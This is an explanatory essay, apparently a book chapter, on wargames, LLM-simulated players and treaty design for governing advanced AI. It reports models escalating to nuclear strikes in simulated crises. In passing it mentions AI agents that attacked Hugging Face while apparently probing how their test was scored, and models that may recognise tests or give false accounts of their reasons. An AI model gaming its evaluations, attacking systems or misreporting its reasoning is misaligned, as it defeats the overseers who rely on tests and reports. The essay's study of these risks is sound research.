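Players also bring habits that instructions don't remove. In 1995 the Defense Department asked for a study of defence against cyberattacks, and RAND's researchers found it hard to stop participants from thinking about how the United States could attack. During the exercise, participants almost always came to take the threat more seriously. They may have learned something true about a neglected problem, or spending a few hours in a vivid simulated crisis may have made the threat feel more likely. The researchers said the same had happened to them, so they were poorly placed to judge which explanation was right.

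### Whether governments have acted on the advice

As of October 2026, no government appears to have said publicly that it adopted a measure because of an Infinite Potential exercise or the European sessions. The closest match is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026, eleven months after Smith and colleagues published the players' request for a back channel. But the attack on Hugging Face and a presidential summit happened in between, and hotlines between rivals have been familiar since the Cold War, so the two governments could easily have thought of it without RAND.

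Influence of this kind may also leave no trace. Serving officials from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce played Robot Insurgency, and one of them could have repeated an idea from it at work without naming the source. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Such involvement is evidence that officials take the subject seriously, but not of any change in policy.

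The 1995 exercises suggest that a year is too short a time to judge. Molander and colleagues recommended that someone in the president's own office should lead the response to cyberattacks. President Clinton appointed a national coordinator in 1998, and Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021. Many other people had asked for the same thing, so RAND can't claim the credit, but anyone who checked in 1997 would have concluded that the government had ignored the advice.

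Some of RAND's AGI recommendations will be easier to assess in 2030 than others. For example, a back channel to Beijing will either exist or not, but the advice in Societal Warfare to "enhance government visibility into frontier AI development" doesn't specify how much visibility would be enough, so almost any new reporting rule could count as compliance.

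## Language models as players and referees

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play Beijing in Robot Insurgency a thousand times without retaining anything from earlier games. If a second team of people played Beijing, RAND would have to find new players for every session. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43 games. With simulated players, a designer can run thousands, change one sentence of the scenario halfway through, and count how often the ending changes. Analytic games attempt the same comparison with human groups, but each run costs much more.

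### How a simulated game runs

Computers could already play wargames in the 1980s, but mostly games with a fixed list of moves. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, introduced Snow Globe, a program for games in which players can propose anything they can put into words. One round works like this:

1. The designer gives each player a role prompt, or "persona", which describes who the player is and what it wants.
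2. The program adds the state of the world, in the form of a record of everything that has happened so far. Players can receive different records if some events are secret.
3. The program asks each player what it does, and the language model answers in ordinary prose.
4. A language model acting as referee receives all the plans and writes an account of what happens over the next month or year.
5. The program adds this account to the record, and the next round begins.

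A person can take over any of these jobs. The program randomises the answers, so no two runs are the same. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the referee's instructions was enough to produce events that no leader had ordered. They point out that the referee relies on the tendency to make things up that people complain about in chatbots. This is a drawback in a game about AI because an invented account of how inspectors caught a secret training run will read as smoothly as a well-founded one.

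In one example, the leaders of two fictional countries dispute a province. A "dove" is instructed to avoid war no matter what, and a "hawk" to pursue its aim even if that means war. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 14 is far too large to be luck. The difference between 1 and 4 could be, since even if the instructions made no difference, at most one of those five wars would fall in the all-dove runs 17% of the time. It would be easy to settle this with a few hundred more runs. But the hawks' instructions already say that war is acceptable, so the result largely reflects what the designers wrote.

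### The early escalation studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would start or worsen wars. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional nation for 14 one-day turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

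They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored level *x* as 2^x − 4, so a peaceful action scores −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. Military strength grew under every model. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time.

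A nation can get a positive score even if most of its actions were peaceful. For example, five peaceful actions and one non-violent escalation add up to 2. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other scoring systems. No people played the same game, so the study can't show that people would have escalated less. The models are from 2023, several generations behind those of 2026.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players in a different game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. By the second move, an AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Language models simulated teams in the same situation, playing 80 games for each version of the set-up.

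The teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o, so greater ability did not make the models more like people. These counts may overstate the similarity, because they include every action for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 human teams are too few to reveal a small one.

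The simulated teams also lacked variety. Describing every member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the team's choices. Members rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often.

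Hogan and Brennen present the results from their dove and hawk personas as evidence that personas do matter. The two findings may be compatible, because Snow Globe's personas changed a leader's goal, while Lamparth and colleagues changed the advisers' personalities but not the president's orders. Models may respond more to goals than to personalities. However, the studies also used different models, and only Snow Globe allowed free-form moves.

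### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

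| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached all-out war twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

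Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules also reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. The models could see from the record how territory had shifted after each turn. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. A player that cares only about winning therefore has a good reason to escalate one step further than its rival and no reason to make a concession. Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may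 have made the models unable to give in, but the territory rule is a simpler explanation.

Language models can differ in how far they escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats in the same scenario under the same rules.

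### Model disposition or game design

In a border-dispute game described in War on the Rocks, war came only once one side, Red, had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers had expected war sooner after reading Rivera and Payne, but the first version of the game produced only nuclear demonstrations, and a second, in which Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, also ended without war. They suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than from the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had earlier attributed it to the texts models learn from, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

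As the researchers admit, a few runs aren't enough to decide between these explanations. More runs wouldn't help much either, because the games differ in at least two ways. Payne's models chose from a menu and had a way to win, while the models in the first two border games wrote their own moves and set their own goals. Either difference, or both, could explain the gap in results.

A better experiment would change these features one at a time. Here is an invented set of results for how often a game turns nuclear:

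| | No objective | Objective of winning the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | 5% | 70% |
| Menu of moves | 15% | 90% |

The objective raises nuclear use by 65 or 75 percentage points and the menu by only 10 or 20, so the objective would be the main cause. The designers could run all four versions with and without the territory rule, and with four different models. Running each of these 32 combinations 50 times would give 1,600 games. Comparing the 800 games that have an objective with the 800 that don't would measure the objective's average effect to within about five percentage points.

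People should also play at least the four basic versions. If human teams with orders to win also choose nuclear weapons from the menu, the models aren't unusually aggressive. Both explanations could be right if models are more prone than people to escalate but show it only when given an objective.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. In each period, its players either attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. A known final period also raised it, which fits what Payne saw with deadlines. These effects held within each model, but some models were much more belligerent than others, so design and disposition both mattered in this game. The study varied the number of players, the time horizon and communication, so it does not show how much the objective and the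 menu contributed to Payne's 95%.

### AI in games with human players

Organisers can also keep the human players and use AI for the other jobs. The US Army War College uses language models to write scenarios for its teaching wargame, according to War Room (2026). This is fairly safe because an instructor can read a scenario before students play it.

*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes a much larger trial. Global 21, the biggest wargame in the US Naval War College's history, had over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed data from the game into MAGE, a system of AI agents that looked for key findings while play continued. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from their own, then compared the two. RAND's economic synthesis had no such separate human analysis.

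Compton and colleagues call these tools "super intelligence", although some are ordinary language models. They warn that the tools can have trouble recognising which player decisions mattered, combining information from different sources, and picking out important events in a large battle. These are the main tasks of a wargame analyst. The AI tools and a new set of combat simulations required more computers, specialists, staff and space. An article in Small Wars Journal claims that AI cut adjudication in US Air Force exercises from hours to minutes. Both accounts could be true, since AI can speed up rulings even if the system needs more people to run it.

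An AI referee may also approve proposals too readily. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of a game about a zombie outbreak, with human teams and an AI referee. The player, who represented the United States, proposed a joint task force to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the next turn's news reported a partnership. Much the same offer to the African Union produced another task force. The referee did let an American stimulus plan run into trouble, and two successful offers don't prove a bias. But a referee that approved proposals too readily would make an AI treaty look easy to negotiate. Organisers could test for this by submitting the same proposal dozens of times, with different wording and from different teams.

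### Simulated governments and AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a game in which models negotiate an AI treaty and human negotiators play the same game for comparison. *TradeWar* (2026) has models bargain over trade in a simplified, anonymised setting, but the paper describes its scope as "non-predictive" and says it isn't meant for policy advice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which is closer in subject, reports that leading models adopt extreme policies in idealised AI development races and that people's choices vary more.

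Too little variety among simulated players can distort a result even when each player is right on average. Suppose that ten governments must all ratify an AI treaty, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all ten ratify 35% of the time. If ten copies of one model play the governments and always make the same decision as each other, all ten ratify in 90% of the runs.

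Running a game many times doesn't correct a model's bias, as the War on the Rocks article stresses. Suppose human negotiators would sign a treaty half the time and a model signs 80% of the time. A thousand runs will give an estimate of about 80%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but that estimate will still be about 30 points too high. Using models from several companies helps only if their biases differ, and they may not, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

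The wording of roles is another source of error. A designer could plausibly write that the American president wants to stay ahead of China or that the president wants to keep Americans safe. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) raises a related problem, that a model's assigned identity can outweigh its incentives. For example, a model playing a Chinese leader might act out a stereotype, whatever the treaty offers China. Designers should therefore write each role in several ways and publish the whole range of results. In a game about AI companies, they should also swap the companies' names to check whether a model favours its own developer.

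Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and might then choose what they think the examiners want or treat a nuclear war as harmless. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated experts were only role-playing, and found that this made no measurable difference. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand how their test was scored. Human players also know they are in a game, but they can explain in the debrief what they would have done differently in office, whereas a model's account of its own reasons may be false.

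Simulated players are easier to justify when the role is itself an AI. The War on the Rocks researchers agree that games between models reveal more about models than about how people would fight, but they still consider such games worthwhile because teams of people and AI may make many future decisions. In exercises like the AI Futures Project's, language models could replace the few people who play the AI systems. The models could play hundreds of copies with different instructions, which would let organisers see whether the copies cooperate. However, a model playing a rogue AI may only be imitating rogue AIs in fiction.

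Models could also look for loopholes in a draft rule, such as the shared trigger for AI companies. A designer might have a thousand simulated companies try to keep improving their AI without breaking the rule, then ask a lawyer whether the most promising tricks would work.

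## Combining the methods into a strategy for humanity

Once a lawyer confirms that a loophole found by a simulated company would work, the drafter can close it. The new wording may then make the rule too slow or give some government a reason to walk out. Planners can use a model to check whether the rule is too slow across many futures, and a game to explore whether a government might walk out. By using the methods in turn, they can find faults that any one method would miss.

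Deciding whether states should agree now to halt certain AI training if a set capability appears requires all of these methods. British politicians are already close to asking this question. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended prohibitions that would extend to developing very powerful AI such as AGI, with the details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs it in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. None of his four proposed guardrails specifies a capability at which training would have to stop.

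### One question in four steps

The planners start with a loop diagram. In the main loop, rising capability leads to a test result that triggers a halt, and the halt slows further gains in capability. A second loop counteracts the first, because companies that expect a halt may hurry to finish their training, which brings the triggering test result sooner. A third loop begins after the halt does. Chip factories keep producing, the idle chips cost their owners money, and the owners press governments to end the halt early.

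The diagram gives the game's organisers a list of people who can affect the outcome, including evaluators, ministers, chip makers and investors. It also shows the delays in confirming the test result, deciding to act on it, and shutting down the training. But any group the planners leave out of the diagram will probably be missing from every later step.

The organisers turn the list into roles and give the players a draft treaty, which requires states to stop all training runs above a certain size once any model passes the test. Suppose one company complies but uses its chips to run copies of its existing model as researchers, as in the earlier trigger game. One government postpones the test so that no model can pass it and trigger the halt. The player for a small country with large data centres offers to host a permanent inspectorate, which the drafters hadn't considered. The drafters then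 add the inspectorate to the treaty, set fixed dates for the tests and limit what large data centres may run during a halt.

The modellers receive the revised treaty and a list of evasions, but not most of the players' reasons for their choices. One government may postpone the test because it fears its own parliament and another because it wants to cheat, yet a simple model would treat both as the same delay. The modellers also can't learn from the game how much an evasion would speed up AI in reality, so they have to ask engineers.

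Suppose that when the trigger fires, a dangerous capability is M months away at full speed. States need L months to stop the training. Afterwards, evasion lets progress continue at a fraction *h* of its old pace. If L is less than M, the dangerous capability arrives this many months after the trigger:

L + (M − L)/h

The engineers guess that *h* is one half under the first draft and one quarter under the revised one. The table shows when the capability arrives in four futures.

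| Future | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months away, states stop in 3 | 21 months | 39 months |
| 12 months away, states stop in 9 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 24 months away, states stop in 3 | 45 months | 87 months |
| 24 months away, states stop in 9 | 39 months | 69 months |

If researchers need 36 months to develop safeguards, the first draft works only when progress is slow. The revised draft also works when progress is fast, provided states stop quickly. With M at 12 and *h* at one quarter, the formula becomes 48 − 3L, which is at least 36 only if states stop within four months. If *h* is one third instead, the formula becomes 36 − 2L, and states would have to stop on the day the trigger fires. The case for the treaty when progress is fast therefore depends heavily on an engineer's guess about *h*, and a minister should be told this before seeing the numbers in the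 table.

The model also assumes that states keep to the halt once it begins. In the second game, new players receive the test result with the revised treaty in force, and the organisers see whether they stop within four months. The scenario then jumps ahead two years. An election has replaced one government, a group of hospitals wants an exemption, and a spy reports that a rival is cheating. If several groups spend six months asking for a second test, the planners have to add a missing loop to their diagram, in which a more expensive halt makes ministers demand more evidence.

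Even if eight groups all keep the treaty, the formula for small samples still allows a failure rate of up to 31% among similar groups. A game played in an afternoon also can't reproduce three years of pressure from angry investors. The second game is therefore better at finding ways the treaty could collapse than at confirming that it would last.

The four steps are not independent tests of a treaty, because whatever one step leaves out is also missing from the steps after it. Information is also lost at each of the three handovers. If an important point has an 80% chance of surviving each one, only about half of such points reach the second game. The planners can reduce the loss by having someone who watched the first game work with the modellers. They can also ask a team that has never seen the diagram to look for weaknesses in the final text.

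### A comparison of three global strategies

A comparison of AI governance strategies from 2024 takes on a larger question than whether to sign one treaty. Its writers reviewed the literature, talked to experts and distinguished three broad strategies:

- **Cooperative development:** several developers work under national and international rules. They use their lead over less responsible developers to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered viruses.
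- **Strategic advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, in law or in practice, and tries to build safe transformative AI before anyone else.
- **Global moratorium:** states stop development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power, and resume once they have adequate safeguards.

The paper then considers how the choice depends on the time left before transformative AI and on how hard it is to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue what people intend. It rates this difficulty from 1 to 10. Today's techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, experimental ones are enough at 4 to 7, and at 8 to 10 alignment needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. The table simplifies the paper's conclusions.

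| Time left | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5–20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium, especially under 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

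If alignment is very hard and time is short, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody could control the result. If alignment is easy and time is short, the main danger is people misusing AI, and the writers think a single dominant project could contain the misuse. With only a year or two left, the writers lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to adapt.

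Their default is cooperative development, which concentrates less power than strategic advantage and gives up fewer benefits than a moratorium. It also leaves more options open, since governments can tighten cooperative rules until they amount to a moratorium. An arms race is much harder to leave, because it destroys the trust that both cooperation and a moratorium need. Ending a moratorium is also dangerous if chips have kept improving, since developers could then make several years' progress very quickly.

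This is useful reasoning about which way each factor should push a government, but the table is a poor basis for choosing a strategy. The paper assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. Yet it considers a moratorium the hardest to enact, and warns that a failed one could be worse than none if it slowed only the careful developers. The table leaves out the moratorium's chance of success, which could change which strategy is best. Suppose cooperative development scores 50, a successful moratorium 90 and a failed one 20. The moratorium then has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above about 43%.

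A government also can't be sure which cell it is in, because serious forecasters in 2026 disagreed by decades about the time left, and researchers disagree about the difficulty of alignment. The choice of strategy also changes the time left. The writers acknowledge that racing speeds up AI, so a government that chose strategic advantage because it expected AI in six years might get it in four.

Both main variables in the 2024 comparison are technical. *Advanced AI Governance* also lists deployment parameters, such as who is likely to build advanced AI, and governance parameters, such as how far people trust the developers. The 2024 comparison discusses several of these in its text, but they don't affect its table. It also didn't use a model or a game to draw the table's boundaries, so a critic who thinks one is misplaced has no calculation to check.

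They do suggest arranging a moratorium in advance so that it begins when AI passes a set threshold, as the treaty in the four-step example does. The second game could test their claim that moving from cooperation to a moratorium is fairly easy. If players who have cooperated for years still can't start a moratorium within four months, cooperative development is less flexible under time pressure than it looks.

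### No single decision-maker

The 2024 comparison is written for people who want to influence Western governments. By "strategic advantage" it means an advantage for the West, and a Chinese planner would hardly score that the same way. No existing office can choose a strategy for both sides. Burnham can put AI on the G20's agenda, but he can't sign a treaty for Washington or Beijing, and his successor might not want a treaty.

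Planners can respond by running the analysis separately for each state, using that state's own values and fears, and looking for terms that each would accept for its own reasons. For example, a halt might be worth 30 points to one state and 20 to another, but leave a third state 10 points worse off. The third state will refuse to sign because it loses, even though the total gain is 40. If the first state gives it something worth 15 points, perhaps guaranteed access to medical AI, all three are better off. A calculation can show that such a deal is possible, and a game can help planners find out what the third state would accept.

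This gets harder with every party whose consent the treaty needs. At least at first, a halt might need only the few states that host leading AI companies or make advanced chips. But companies could then move to countries outside the treaty, so those countries gain bargaining power as soon as the others sign.

### Values and future people

The 2024 comparison ranks outcomes as well as strategies. Its first priority is to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing. Its second is to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and its third is to avoid a future that locks in any one set of values, even good ones. It suggests that people with quite different ethical views could accept this order.

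The hardest question about a halt, how to weigh people alive today against future generations, remains unresolved. Someone who is ill today might die because the halt delayed a medicine, while most of the people it protects could be born after 2100. A high discount rate makes those future people count for very little, and a rate near zero lets them outweigh almost everyone alive. Choosing the rate is therefore a moral judgment, even though it looks like a technical setting in a model.

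Planners can act before resolving this by scoring the treaty under several sets of values and looking for changes that help under most of them, such as an exemption for narrow medical systems. They can also favour terms that later governments can undo. A halt that ends after five years unless states renew it leaves more choice than a permanent ban, though a company eager to resume could wait for it to expire.

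Organisers could also have one player represent people living in 2100, with the right to demand an explanation for any irreversible move. That player could only guess what those people will want, but the other players would have to explain why they were taking the risk, and the organisers would have a record of their explanations.

### Who takes part

RAND's players were mostly American officials and analysts. CIGI and its Canadian government partner invited people from government, academia and business. Inviting such players is a sensible way to learn how a cabinet might react, since former officials know how cabinets work, but a poor way to learn what the rest of the world would want from a treaty.

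Exercises elsewhere have begun from other concerns. Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *The future of AI in Africa*, describe a project that four young African researchers shaped. It began with a review of earlier work and a search for trends, followed by online workshops in the second half of 2022 and a meeting in Dakar. The participants developed four scenarios with a 25-year view:

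- Rural communities run technology hubs as cooperatives and become leaders in innovation.
- In 2050, people clash over whether African identity is communal or individual, and technology companies exploit the quarrel to sell their products.
- Citizens make decisions about data and AI through a game-like public system.
- African developers build AI around local knowledge and traditions, and export it.

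As summarised, none of the four recommendations depends on who builds AGI first. They include investment in energy, control over African data, and new institutions. A player with these priorities might ask whether a halt would freeze Africa's disadvantage in place, or who would own the data that inspectors collect. American officials could easily leave both questions out of the loop diagram.

The project's scenarios are good evidence of concerns that other exercises miss, but weak evidence of what most Africans think, because four researchers can't represent a continent. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues also say they wanted to promote inclusive, locally owned AI, and Canadian and Swedish public agencies funded the wider programme.

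Similar efforts have continued. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Scenarios for change* describes a September 2025 workshop in Palmira, Colombia, on digital technology in food, land and water systems, where participants asked whose needs would come first. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* set out an African agenda before the United Nations opened its first Global AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, so that participants in the Dialogue would not just respond to agendas set elsewhere.

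Planners can recruit much more widely. One recent survey on global risks collected 1,200 possible warning signs from 790 people in 132 countries. But when people join matters as much as how many do. A Kenyan official who joins only for the second game can reject the treaty but can no longer change what it is about. Her best chance to do that is when the planners draw the diagram.

### Shared models and public deliberation

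States that negotiate using the same model argue about the same numbers, as the states on the Colorado River did, but they also share the model's mistakes. Suppose five governments check the halt treaty, and each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if they work independently, but 20% if they all rely on the same model.

Five separate models help less if their builders think alike. If there is a 5% chance that a shared belief hides a flaw from all the builders, the chance that everyone misses it is at least 5%, however many models they build. A reasonable compromise is to share the data and software but ask rival teams to write their own causal relationships. One team might assume that computing power drives AI progress, and another that new ideas do.

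In April 2025, Lempert made a broader argument for using several models. He considers some transformation of society inevitable after 75 years of extraordinary growth in human activity, and expects it to surprise experts as well as governments. Under such conditions, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. He recommends using many models, learning as events unfold, and what he calls "deliberation with analysis", in which experts, decision-makers and the public develop policies together.

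Lempert (2025) wrote in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* that experts should help find policies that produce good outcomes whatever the future brings. That standard is too demanding for a halt on AI training, because even the revised treaty fails if progress is fast and states react slowly. Analysts can tell the public which futures would defeat the treaty and what guarding against them would require, but somebody still has to decide which risks to accept.

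Advisers who use several models also have to decide how to report the results. Bschir and Lohse's *On Elephants and Octopuses* contrasts Stephen John's "representative" model of pluralistic advice with their own "integrative" one. For the halt, advisers might show ministers each model's result separately or combine the results into one recommendation. Separate results make it easier to see which assumption people disagree about. But they also let each government quote the model it likes, so the parties should agree beforehand on how many models the treaty has to pass.

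A British project is trying to combine expert analysis with public deliberation on AI. In *The Odyssean Process*, the Odyssean Institute (2023) proposed that experts identify trends and uncertainties, modellers explore many possible futures, and an assembly of about 100 citizens then decide what to recommend. The Institute said at the time that nobody had combined all three steps. The first full attempt began in February 2026 with foresight exercises by experts on AI risk and was due to end in November with a National Citizens' Assembly on AI, according to *It is a major privilege to be able to announce our progress*. No results appear to be public yet. The Institute was still hiring for the causal loop modelling as the assembly approached, so it is unclear how much of the modelling the citizens could use.

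One reader of the original design objected that ordinary citizens can't check sophisticated models, so whoever controls the model could quietly control the assembly. The Odyssean Institute replied that citizens could first deliberate without the experts' findings, would learn the limits of the models, and would make the final decision. These measures protect citizens' values from early influence, but they don't help citizens notice a bad equation. The reader suggested having several expert teams present competing models, which would help more because each team has a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

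Another reader doubted that citizens would judge catastrophic risks well. He argued that residents in British planning decisions give more weight to a nearby building site than to the wider benefits of new homes. The Institute answered that deciding whom to protect, and what to give up to do so, is a moral question that experts can't settle alone. Both points seem right, and they suggest dividing the work. Citizens could decide how many delayed medicines they would accept for a given reduction in risk, while engineers estimate how fast AI would progress during a halt.

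All this takes time. RAND's work on a coastal plan for Louisiana involved dozens of workshops over two years. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. The Institute's answer is to do the slow work before a crisis, so that governments have something ready when one comes. An agreement made now about a future trigger is meant to provide this, but planners may have to start with a rough version and improve it while it is in force.

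### Scenarios that change behaviour

Publishing a scenario can change what happens, because officials and companies can read it and act on it. A list of the ways players found to evade a treaty would help its drafters, but also any company that wanted to evade it. The 2026 proposal for a shared open-source policy model raises a similar danger, that AI companies could use the model to predict what policy organisations will do and reach important officials first. Organisers can limit the problem by giving drafters the list of evasions privately and publishing it after they have closed the gaps.

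Games about an AI race raise a subtler worry, that they make racing seem natural. RAND's coordination game shows how this could happen. With a cost of 30, a country that holds back gets 60 if its rival also holds back and 10 if the rival accelerates. A country that accelerates gets 50 or 30. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10 + 50q > 30 + 20q,

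which means when *q* is above two-thirds. Suppose an official puts *q* at 75%, then plays a game in which everyone races and lowers the estimate to 60%. Accelerating now looks better to her, although the rival hasn't changed at all. If the rival's officials learn of this and lower their own estimate, both countries may race because of what happened in a game.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Development, knowledge politics and imagining the future of AI in Africa* makes a similar but broader argument that the ideals people adopt when they imagine AI's future will shape what AI does for Africa. It also criticises the idea of intelligence behind AGI for reflecting unjust social hierarchies. By this argument, a game that treats AGI as the goal influences its players before play begins.

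Defenders of race games can reply that a vivid disaster may put people off racing, and that a scenario which does this has succeeded even though its story turns out to be false. Proud Prophet reportedly had this effect on Caspar Weinberger, and the American player in Intelligence Rising was disturbed by how quickly he had given up on cooperation. Refusing to discuss a race also wouldn't prevent one, since companies and governments were competing before most officials had played any of these games.

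Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. The organisers of Intelligence Rising could ask players in their surveys how likely a rival is to hold back. They could also randomly assign some groups to a version in which teams can win together. If players' trust in the rival fell only in the version where just one team can win, they would have good reason to change that rule before inviting more officials to play.
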